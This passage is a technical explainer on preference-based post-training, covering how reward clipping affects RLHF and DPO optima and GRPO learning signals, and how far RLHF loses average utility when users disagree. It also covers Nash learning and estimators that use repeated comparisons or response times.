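As in the first section, rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward as λ·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls the log-ratio term the policy's implicit reward. Anyone with both policies can use it to compute the reward differences for which the trained policy is optimal, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains.

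After training on clipped rewards, this calculation recovers the clipped reward. In the three-response example, λ·log(π/π_ref) for the unclipped policy is 2.16, −0.84 and −4.84, with gaps of 3 and 4, as in the learned reward. For the clipped policy, it is 1.93, −1.07 and −1.07, with gaps of 3 and 0, so the policy no longer contains the information that the worst response was worse than the poor one.

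Some methods use this log-ratio as a reward. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) takes it from a model already trained with DPO. Taking it from a model trained on clipped rewards would be riskier, because at the exact optimum any two responses that had been below the floor would get the same score. In a real model their scores would differ somewhat, but the differences would come from training noise and the way the network generalises rather than from raters' choices.

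### Why the equivalence with DPO fails

DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with the log-ratio λ·log(π/π_ref). Gölz and colleagues show that the DPO loss then matches, term by term, the loss for fitting a reward model. The best DPO policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), where r is the learned reward before any clipping. This holds even when users disagree, because it depends only on the form of the two losses.

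RLHF reaches the same policy as DPO if it trains on r, but generally not if it trains on the clipped reward r_c. In the three-response example with λ = 1, the worst response has a probability of 0.5% under DPO and 21% under RLHF with the floor.

Changing the KL weight cannot fix this. Under DPO with weight λ', the odds of the poor response against the worst one are ½·exp(4/λ'). They approach 1:2 only as λ' goes to infinity, where the good response's probability returns to 10%. The floor changes the policy because it adds 4 points to the worst response and nothing to the poor one, whereas adding the same constant to every reward would leave the policy unchanged. The equivalence holds after clipping only if the clip changes the rewards of all reachable responses to a prompt by the same amount, which in practice usually means that it changes none.

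DPO would learn the clipped policy only if raters split evenly between the poor response and the worst one, and preferred the good response to the worst one 95% of the time. The real raters preferred the poor response to the worst one 98% of the time, and the good response to the worst one 99.9% of the time. Clipping therefore weakens preferences between responses above the floor and those below it, and erases preferences among those below it. Whether that is a reason to prefer DPO depends on how accurate the erased differences were.

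Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence can fail even without clipping. They require the RLHF optimum to favour the response that raters prefer, which it does not do when π_ref favours the other response strongly enough. But if the optimum is exact and the policy is fully flexible, the substitution that Gölz and colleagues use is valid whichever response π_ref favours. Suppose π_ref gives the preferred of two responses a probability of 1%, the reward gap is 1 and λ = 1. RLHF and DPO both raise that probability to 2.7%. Both still favour the response that raters liked less, which is a fair concern about the two methods, but their optima are the same.

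Whenever the reference policy favours the worse of two responses below the floor, the clipped optimum does too. In the three-response example, π_ref favours the worst response over the poor one by 2 to 1. The learned reward gap of 4 easily outweighs this preference, so the unclipped policy favours the poor response. Clipping reduces the gap to 0, so the clipped policy still favours the worst one.

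### How far real training matches the exact optimum

These results describe the exact optimum of the objective, which training may not reach. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's score. Both methods aim at the same objective, so PPO must have stopped short of the best policy. A PPO run with clipped rewards may likewise stop short of π_c.

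The results also assume a fully flexible policy that can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. Gölz and colleagues make the same assumption, which is common in the theoretical literature. A neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, so training that makes one response less likely also affects similar ones. The worst response to a prompt may become less likely if it resembles a response to another prompt that scores badly but above the floor, or more likely if it shares phrases with a good response. The probability ratio between two responses below the floor can thus move away from its reference value, even though the comparison between them does not contribute to the change.

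Finally, the pull towards the reference ratios comes from the KL penalty. If the training code also clips the log-ratios in that penalty, as in the setting Tang and colleagues study, the pull disappears between responses whose log-ratios have reached the same end of the clipping range. Neither the reward nor the penalty then favours any particular split of probability between them.

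## What happens to the learning signal during training

The exact optimum is where training should end. But training uses sampled responses, and a policy that starts far from the optimum may learn nothing from the reward on some prompts.

### The policy gradient below the floor

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score θ_y, called a logit, for each response, and π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). The gradient of the clipped objective J_c is then

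∂J_c/∂θ_y = π(y)·A(y), with A(y) = r_c(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − J_c(π).

The advantage A(y) is the response's clipped reward minus its KL penalty, compared with the policy's average for the same quantity. If y and z are both below the floor, their clipped rewards cancel:

A(y) − A(z) = −λ·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(z)/π_ref(z))].

Only the KL term can make their advantages differ. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the advantages are equal. The table gives the first gradient for the three-response example from the previous section.

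| Response | π_ref | Learned reward | Gradient, no clipping | Gradient, floor of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Poor | 0.3 | −2 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Worst | 0.6 | −6 | −1.14 | −0.18 |

Without clipping, the average reward is −4.1, so the poor response is better than average and its logit rises. The floor lifts the average to −1.7. Both bad responses then have an advantage of −0.3, and both logits fall.

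The worst response's logit falls twice as fast only because the policy produces that response twice as often. If π_ref had favoured the poor response by 2 to 1, the poor response's logit would have fallen faster. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses below the floor can therefore drift during training, regardless of which one raters preferred. The KL term pulls the ratio back towards its reference value.

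A neural network has no separate logit for each response. Training instead averages A(y)·∇log π(y) over the sampled responses, so the clipped reward still gives the same weight to any two samples below the floor.

### Four samples from one prompt

PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a second network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

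The four sampled attempts at the hard proof from earlier have learned rewards of −4, −5, −7 and −8. Their mean is −6, so the advantages are 2, 1, −1 and −2 before division by the standard deviation. A floor of −3 raises all four rewards to −3, so their differences from the mean and their standard deviation are all zero. Implementations set the advantages to zero in this case to avoid dividing by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO gradient then vanishes, leaving only the gradient of the KL penalty, if there is one. At the start of training, the KL gradient is also zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

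Now suppose the best attempt scores −2.99, just above the floor.

| Learned reward | Clipped reward | GRPO advantage, no clipping | GRPO advantage, floor of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.99 | −2.99 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| −5 | −3 | 0.39 | −0.58 |
| −7 | −3 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| −8 | −3 | −1.17 | −0.58 |

The best attempt now scores only 0.01 higher than the others, a gap that would correspond to winning 50.2% of comparisons. The standard deviation is similarly small, so dividing by it turns this gap into a full-sized update. The attempts at −5 and −8 get equal advantages, although raters would prefer the one at −5 95% of the time.

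When rewards are clipped at a floor of −3 and all but one response in a group are at the floor, GRPO makes the same update whether the remaining response scores −2.99 or 3. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that if one response in a group of G has a non-zero reward and the rest have zero, its advantage is √(G−1) when the reward is positive and −√(G−1) when it is negative, whatever the reward's size. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change GRPO advantages, so this result also applies when the other responses are all at the floor. A reward-model error that moves one score from −3.01 to −2.99 can therefore turn a group with no signal into one with a strong and possibly mistaken signal.

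Other algorithms avoid the magnification by not dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference that changes the objective. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which gives the best attempt an advantage of 0.0075 and the others −0.0025. Noise then does little harm, but the model learns almost nothing from the prompt.

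The magnification matters most when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The paper's explanation is that each reward is a true value plus noise, and when the true values are close together, the division mostly enlarges the noise. A floor that leaves only a small gap between the rewards in a group creates the same conditions, though these runs did not test one.

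The damage does not always occur. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies language models that make recommendations, an item's reward was the share of respondents who had named it. The division could give an item named by one of 40 respondents the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on response length, trained without trouble, and the paper describes the magnification as a worst case.

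### Early training and hard prompts

If the policy produces a response at or below the floor with probability m, all G samples in a group are at or below it with probability m^G. In the three-response example, m is 0.9 at the start, so 66% of groups of four give no reward signal. At the clipped optimum, m is 0.31 and the share falls to 0.9%. Most groups without a signal therefore occur early in training, when the policy has the most room to improve.

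On a hard prompt this early phase can last much longer. If one response in a thousand is above the floor, 99.2% of groups of eight give no learning signal. Che and colleagues calculate the same figure for a model that almost always declines to answer, and find that increasing the group size to 256 lowers it only to 77.4%.

Without a floor, the model could still learn to write proofs that score −4 instead of −8. The better attempts might contain a correct definition or a valid first step, and producing them more often could make a good proof easier to reach. Whether this happens depends on how the network generalises. With the floor at −3, the model gets no reward signal from the prompt until it samples a response that scores higher than that.

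Work on verifiable rewards offers indirect evidence, because a checker that marks every wrong answer 0 also produces groups of responses with identical rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. When the model trained on them, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper also trained models on problems grouped by how often the untrained model solved them. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks.

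| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| Full set | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| Sometimes solved in eight attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Never solved in eight attempts | 31.9 | 35.5 |

Training only on the unsolved problems left the smaller model about where it started and made the larger one slightly worse.

The paper then reports training runs on single problems. On three of the ten hard problems, the model never earned a reward, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark stayed within about a point of the initial 64%. On another, the reward rose from 0.02 to 1.00 while MATH-500 accuracy fell to 48%. On the problems that lowered accuracy, many of the rare successes were correct answers reached by shortcuts or faulty reasoning, and GRPO reinforced them. A lone response above the clipping floor carries a similar risk if its score is a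 reward-model error. Some hard problems did help, and training on one raised MATH-500 accuracy to 71.4%.

These experiments can't show how much a reward floor hurts training in RLHF, because the checker already gave all wrong answers the same score. A learned reward model gives bad responses different scores, and clipping removes those differences.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful diagnostic, the share of prompts whose sampled responses do not all have the same reward. A developer could compute it from the same samples before and after clipping. The drop would be the share of prompts that lost their learning signal because clipping made their rewards identical.

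Several methods deal with silent groups by changing which prompts the model trains on. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which replaces such groups with new ones, and GRESO, which tries to predict and skip them. RL-ZVP instead constructs advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Che and colleagues prove that discarding silent groups and sampling more leaves the expected reward-driven change per sampled response unchanged. Each update is larger but requires more samples. None of these methods recovers the raters' preferences among responses below the floor.

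A ceiling can remove the learning signal from groups later in training, once the policy mostly produces responses above it. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the corresponding case in which every answer is correct, and considers adding artificial failures to the group. The correct answers then all have the same positive advantage, so the reward still provides no ranking among them.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

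Learning can slow down even when a group still provides some signal. The variance of the reward under the current policy equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. Clipping never widens the difference between two rewards, so it never raises the variance. In the three-response example, the floor lowers the variance from 6.09 to 0.81 at the start of training and shortens the gradient vector by about three quarters.

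Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that low variance forces the gradient to be small. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on one prompt has length at most

6·L·γ·(standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the output length and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt can have a tiny gradient while its responses are still bad. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't solve this, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch and the low-variance prompts still contribute little to it.

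The paper tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models. Three of the datasets had many prompts with near-zero reward variance and low rewards. On one of them, NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not improve on that. Supervised training beforehand raised the average to 0.54.

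The slow progress could also be due to unlucky sampling, so Razin and colleagues ran tests on classification tasks, where they could compute exact gradients. The correct label earned 1 and every wrong label earned −1. For some inputs, they had pretrained the model to spread its probability over only wrong labels. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly did. A reward floor set above the scores of nearly all the policy's responses likewise gives those responses the same reward, and exact gradients would not fix this.

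One reason to run instruction tuning before RLHF is that a model that already produces some responses above the floor will have fewer groups that provide no learning signal. In the NarrativeQA experiments, supervised training on 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough to get 96% of the reward achieved with the full supervised phase. However, the 2023 experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

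Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the work to RLHF. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3),

if other quantities stay the same. A thousandfold fall in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for any measure of reward, including the true one, and however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

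Another of their proofs uses a reward function that closely resembles a clipped one. It gives one good response a high reward and every other response the same low reward. Training is fast if the initial policy already produces the good response often enough. If that response is very unlikely, training can take arbitrarily long, even though another reward function would train the same policy quickly.

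The experiments used several reward models to train Pythia-2.8B, with a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. One reward function kept the stand-in's ranking of every pair of responses but shrank the gaps between their rewards, giving a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked the policy's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. All were normalised to a common scale. The perfectly accurate reward function raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, though this figure comes from only a handful of reward models.

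Clipping removes the rankings among responses below the floor as well as shrinking gaps, so this test probably understates the harm when most responses are below the floor. When training ran long enough, true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

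Standardising the rewards across a batch after clipping would multiply every remaining gap by the same factor, so tied responses would stay tied and prompts with low reward variance would still affect training less than others.

### A region with no gradient

Che and colleagues directly test what happens when clipping removes part of a training signal, using models that should decline to answer when unsure. In one method they study, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The score is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the gradient of the expected score with respect to c is 2(q − c), which pushes c towards q from either side.

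They then clipped the signal so that all confidence reports below a threshold got the same score. Reporting the true chance still earned the highest expected score, but below the threshold other reports did equally well, and the gradient there was zero. With a threshold of 0.750, the learned confidence settled at 0.7499 when the pull towards the starting parameters was moderate. With a stronger pull, it stayed above the threshold, and the model answered questions it should have declined. Clipping did not improve the final decisions at any strength they tested, and sometimes made them worse.

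The clipping results come from simulations of a small mathematical model with two types of question, not from a language model. The simulations move a single number along a line, so the signal disappears as soon as that number crosses the threshold. A language model samples many different responses, and any above the floor still supply a gradient.

The paper's language-model experiments tested a different source of zero gradients. Qwen2.5-1.5B earned 1 for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and got 0 for declining. In all three runs, its median probability of trying to answer 500 questions that it could usually answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. By the end, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty on the decision to answer were both essentially zero. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter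 model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

In the formula at the start of this section, π(y) multiplies the whole advantage, including its KL term, so the KL penalty barely pulls back a response that has become very rare. If two rare responses both have rewards below the clipping floor, the ratio of their probabilities may therefore stay far from its value under the reference model for a long time.

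PPO's ratio clip also removes the reward gradient for some responses, but only until the next batch. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the ratio clip leaves the KL gradient unchanged. With reward clipping, if the floor and reward model are fixed, responses that score below the floor stay tied for the whole run.

### Extreme scores and noisy gradients

Developers have a good reason to accept some of this loss, because a few extreme scores can make the estimated gradient vary greatly from batch to batch. Within a group, extreme scores also distort the advantages of every other response, as when the model samples the full draft, the one-line apology and the brush-off alongside a garbled reply that scores −30.

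| Response | Learned reward | GRPO advantage, no clipping | GRPO advantage, floor of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 2 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| One-line apology | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brush-off | −1 | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| Garbled reply | −30 | −1.73 | −1.43 |

Without clipping, the garbled reply lowers the mean reward so much that training reinforces the brush-off almost as strongly as the full draft. A floor of −3 is enough to restore a clear gap between those two replies, and it still gives the garbled reply the lowest advantage. Raising the floor to −0.5 would give the brush-off and the garbled reply the same advantage, −0.94, which would remove a useful distinction between them.

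*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers have to deal with an outlier before normalising, because reducing its advantage afterwards leaves the other advantages just as distorted. But clipping first doesn't always help. If the other three responses in a group of four all score 0, their advantages are 0.58 each and the outlier's is −1.73, whether the outlier scores −30 or is clipped to −3. The paper's method instead scores each response in two ways and gives it less influence on the group when its training score is suspiciously high compared with the other score. This doubles the number of scoring calls, and it targets inflated scores rather than very low ones.

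How tight a floor should be also depends on how noisy the gradient is. Tang and colleagues recommend widening the clipping range for the log-ratios in the KL penalty as the number of samples grows, because averaging already reduces the noise. Their theorem does not cover reward clipping, but the same reasoning suggests a looser floor when a developer can use more samples.

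## How much average utility RLHF can lose when users disagree

The losses so far are measured in learned reward, but users care about utility. In the first section's example of disagreement, the one-line apology had an average utility of 0.14 and the full draft had 0.30, yet the apology earned a slightly higher reward. With no KL constraint, RLHF would always produce the apology and give users less than half the average utility they could have had.

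### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure. In their model, users have different utilities but share one Bradley–Terry temperature β. An alignment method receives the comparisons, π_ref and a KL budget τ, and returns a policy π within that budget. Its result on that problem is the ratio

max AvgUtil(π′) / AvgUtil(π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ with KL(π′‖π_ref) ≤ τ. The distortion of the method is the largest value the ratio can take over all populations, comparison distributions, reference policies and budgets, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. In the email example the ratio is 0.30/0.14, or 2.1.

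The benchmark policy may use the true utilities, but it has the same KL budget as the method, so a method is not penalized for failing to produce responses that no policy within that budget could reach. Gölz and colleagues fix the budget in advance because, if the benchmark could move only as far as the method's own policy had moved, a method that never changed the model would score a perfect 1.

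Distortion measures the loss in average utility as a ratio. Choosing a response with an average utility of 0.001 over one with 0.1 counts as a factor of 100, though users lose less than 0.1. Users lose about five times as much when a response with 0.5 is chosen over one with 1, but this counts only as a factor of 2. Differences among poor responses can therefore affect distortion as much as differences among good ones, and a reward floor can remove them.

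The ratio also depends on where zero utility lies. If both poor responses were worth 0.5 more to every user, raters would still make the same choices between them, because choices depend only on utility differences, but the ratio would fall from 100 to 1.2. We can't tell from comparisons alone which case describes real users.

### Why the sigmoid costs a factor of about β/2

If the chance of winning rose in a straight line with the utility difference, average win rates would reveal differences in average utility. The sigmoid σ is not straight, but two straight lines enclose it. Let d = u(x) − u(y) be one user's utility difference. For d between 0 and 1, σ(βd) − 1/2 lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope βL with L = 1/4. It lies above the chord from d = 0 to d = 1, which has slope βℓ with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For negative d the two lines swap roles. Since utilities are never negative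 and ℓ is at most L, both cases give

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over users turns it into a statement about average utility. Writing p(x ≻ y) for the share of comparisons that x wins against y,

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·AvgUtil(x) − ℓ·AvgUtil(y)).

If x wins at least half of the comparisons, the left-hand side is zero or more. The average utility of y is then at most L/ℓ times that of x, where

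L/ℓ = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For large β, this factor is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value of β by supposing that a user picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 in 1% of comparisons. Then β is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34.

No method can guarantee a smaller factor if each user supplies only one comparison. In one example, β = 5 and there are many responses, one of them special. About 2.5% of users value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The special response therefore has an average utility of 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of the others. But the few users with a strong preference exactly balance the many with a weak one, so every comparison is a fair coin flip, whichever response is special. A method can only guess which one it is, and with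 enough responses it will almost always guess wrong.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns in that user's answers. The lower limit still holds for any method, including RLHF without a KL constraint, that rarely chooses a response that loses the majority vote against each of the others.

### RLHF without a KL constraint

As the KL constraint loosens, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, the average win rate against responses drawn from μ. This winner w need not beat the best response x* directly, so the argument has to go through μ. Applying the linear bounds to both Borda scores gives

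L·AvgUtil(w) + (L − ℓ)·AvgUtil(μ) ≥ ℓ·AvgUtil(x*).

The winner also wins at least half of its comparisons with responses from μ, so AvgUtil(μ) is at most (L/ℓ)·AvgUtil(w). Substituting this into the inequality, we find that the average utility of x* is at most (L/ℓ)² times that of w. The distortion of unconstrained RLHF is therefore at most of order β². Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion is at least about β when β is large. The table evaluates their formulas.

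| β | Lower limit for any method, one comparison per user | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The populations behind the lower bound for RLHF combine disagreement with a lopsided comparison distribution. One for β = 10 has three kinds of user:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
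|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45% | 1 | 0 | 0.00101 |
| 99.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.00101 |

Suppose one of the two responses raters see is almost always b. Both a and c beat b just over half the time, with c winning very slightly more often. RLHF therefore chooses c, although a has eight times the average utility of c and beats it in direct comparisons, which raters almost never make.

### How a KL constraint can make the loss exponential

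A KL constraint keeps the policy near a model that already works, but this doesn't always limit the loss of average utility. The constraint can rule out the best response and force RLHF to choose between responses that it ranks badly. Gölz and colleagues use three responses to show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Here is a version of their example with β = 10.

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
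|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.0002 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0.9998 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.09998 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Nearly every comparison includes c, so the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c, which is rare for both. The majority chooses a over c slightly more often than b over c, which gives a about 8 extra wins per 100,000 comparisons with c. The minority almost always chooses b over c but splits evenly between a and c, which gives b about 10 extra wins. Overall, b beats c in 0.0245% of their comparisons, and a beats c in 0.0223%. With c's reward set to zero, the learned rewards are −8.31 for b and −8.41 for a.

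The reward model thus gives b a reward about 0.09 higher than a's, although a's average utility is about 500 times greater and a would beat b 73% of the time in a direct comparison. No set of three scores can match all three win rates, and the maximum-likelihood fit is inaccurate on a versus b because raters hardly ever see that pair. This error occurs only when μ is very uneven, with c at least about 21,000 times as common in the comparisons as a and b are individually. The full proof gets the same imbalance from a uniform μ by including tens of thousands of interchangeable copies of c.

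Without a KL constraint, RLHF would avoid this loss by choosing c, the best response. But suppose that π_ref almost never produces c and splits the rest of its probability evenly between a and b. A KL budget of log 2 (about 0.69) is enough to move all the probability from an even split onto either a or b, but not enough to make c common. The best policy within this budget shifts probability to a, while RLHF shifts it to b, and the ratio of their average utilities approaches 500 as c's reference probability goes to zero. With the minority shares used in the proof, the ratio is about 220 for β = 10 and 2.4 million for β = 20. DPO has the same distortion because it reaches the same policy.

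This result occurs because a and b both score about 8 points below c, the tiny gap between their scores favors the worse of the two, and π_ref restricts the policy to a and b. Clipping both scores to the same floor would remove the gap.

How far out of reach c has to be is easy to underestimate. A gap of 0.09 moves the policy decisively only if the KL weight λ is much smaller than 0.09. With c unavailable and λ = 1, RLHF gives b 52% and a 48%, and the ratio is only 1.1. But a small λ also magnifies c's 8-point lead, so the policy returns to c unless π_ref makes c extraordinarily rare. With a budget of log 2, the figures are:

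| Reference probability of c | RLHF: a | RLHF: b | RLHF: c | Ratio to the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 44% | 50% | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| 10^(−50) | 22% | 77% | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| 10^(−367) | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.0001% | about 480 |

A particular text of several hundred words can have a probability of 10^(−367), because that probability is a product of many small factors, one for each word. It is harder to imagine a model assigning so little probability to a whole kind of response that raters see almost every time. The exponential bound is correct for the worst case, but at β = 10 a reference policy that merely produces c rarely is far from that case.

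The loss can be worse if the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws from μ. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three equally large groups of users. Each step takes all the utility from the group that likes the current response most and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of that amount. For β = 5, if every group starts with a utility of one third, the next response gives them 0, 0.49 and 0.49. It wins 50.9% of comparisons with the first response, although average utility has fallen from 0.333 to 0.325. If raters almost always see neighbouring responses in the chain, the learned reward rises at every step while average utility falls towards zero, so the distortion has no upper limit for any fixed β.

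### Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF goes wrong in these examples because it reduces the win rates to one score per response. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the pairwise win rates. It treats alignment as a game between two players, who each choose a policy within the KL budget and try to produce the response that raters prefer. The method returns an equilibrium policy π_N, which no policy within the budget beats more than half the time.

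The bound on its distortion takes one step. Let π* be the policy with the highest average utility within the budget. Since π* is one of the possible opponents, π_N wins at least half of its comparisons with π*. The linear bound from earlier then gives

0 ≤ L·AvgUtil(π_N) − ℓ·AvgUtil(π*),

so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, or about β/2. This matches the lower limit for any method with one comparison per user, and it holds for every μ, π_ref and τ. A version with a KL penalty instead of a budget has the same guarantee against all policies no further from π_ref than its own.

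In the exponential example, a beats b 73% of the time, so with c out of reach, Nash learning moves to a. It can use this comparison even when the comparison has little effect on RLHF's fit, but raters must compare a and b often enough to estimate the win rate. If a and b each make up one in a million of the responses that raters see, only one comparison in 500 billion is between the two. In the theorem of Gölz and colleagues, the error from limited data includes a term that grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's probability under μ.

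### When raters compare the model's own responses

The exponential example depends on μ differing from π_ref, since raters nearly always see a response that the model almost never produces. If raters instead compared responses drawn from π_ref, nearly every useful comparison would be between a and b. The fitted reward would then be 1.0 higher for a than for b, and RLHF would shift the model towards a.

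Gölz and colleagues left open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when μ = π_ref. They knew that the lower bound of about β from the unconstrained case still applies, but they had no upper bound. An upper bound is hard to prove because a KL-constrained policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, while the Borda argument covers only the order of the rewards. Oko and colleagues have since given an answer for RLHF with clipped rewards.

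### Recovering average utility from comparisons

The lower bound assumes that users can disagree in any way and that the method has only one choice from each user. The factor of β/2 is unavoidable only under these assumptions, and later work relaxes one or the other.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) limits how users can disagree by assuming that their utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a normal distribution. Under this assumption, the response with the higher average utility wins the majority vote in every pair. The paper's estimator computes scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, minimizing the number of errors instead of the usual logarithmic loss. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, with artificial users modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from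 12% of pairs to 8%.

The same paper explains why the standard fit neglects users with strong preferences. When the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences, with each user weighted by the average variance of their choices. A user with strong preferences chooses predictably, so the variance is small and the user gets little weight. In an example with two options, 70% of users prefer the first by 1 unit and 30% prefer the second by M units. The standard fit picks the first however large M is. The sign estimator would do no better here, because the disagreement isn't symmetric and the first option wins the majority vote.

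Asking the same user more than once gives information about how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per user is not enough to tell an indifferent population from one split between two strong, opposite preferences. Under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per user can be enough to recover the whole distribution of user types.

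*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many repeats a platform needs without such conditions. The goal is to rank AI models by average utility, and Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two of them. The obvious approach, which averages estimates of each user's utility difference from d answers to the same question, can fail because each estimate is biased. For example, if the true difference is 1, the largest possible value, the estimate can only be too low. The bias shrinks like 1/√d, so the approach can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

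A corrected estimate needs far fewer. For a model that wins W of the d comparisons, it is

(H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

Its expected value equals the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true utility difference, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially with d. About log(1/Δ) repeats are therefore enough, and Aiyer and Shao prove that every method needs at least that order of repeats in the worst case. Their result requires β to be known and repeated answers to be independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember the first answer. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. An early-2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

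If response times are recorded, one choice from each anonymous rater is enough to estimate the average utility difference between two options. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility difference, so strong preferences tend to produce fast choices. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The paper proves that an average of the choices, with suitable weights that depend on response time, converges to the average utility difference. The threshold is unknown, but it can be estimated from the same response times.

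The method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of human choices between sooner and later rewards, where estimates from choices alone levelled off at a biased value. It assumes all raters share one threshold. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, and for long answers the estimator would have to separate reading time from decision time.

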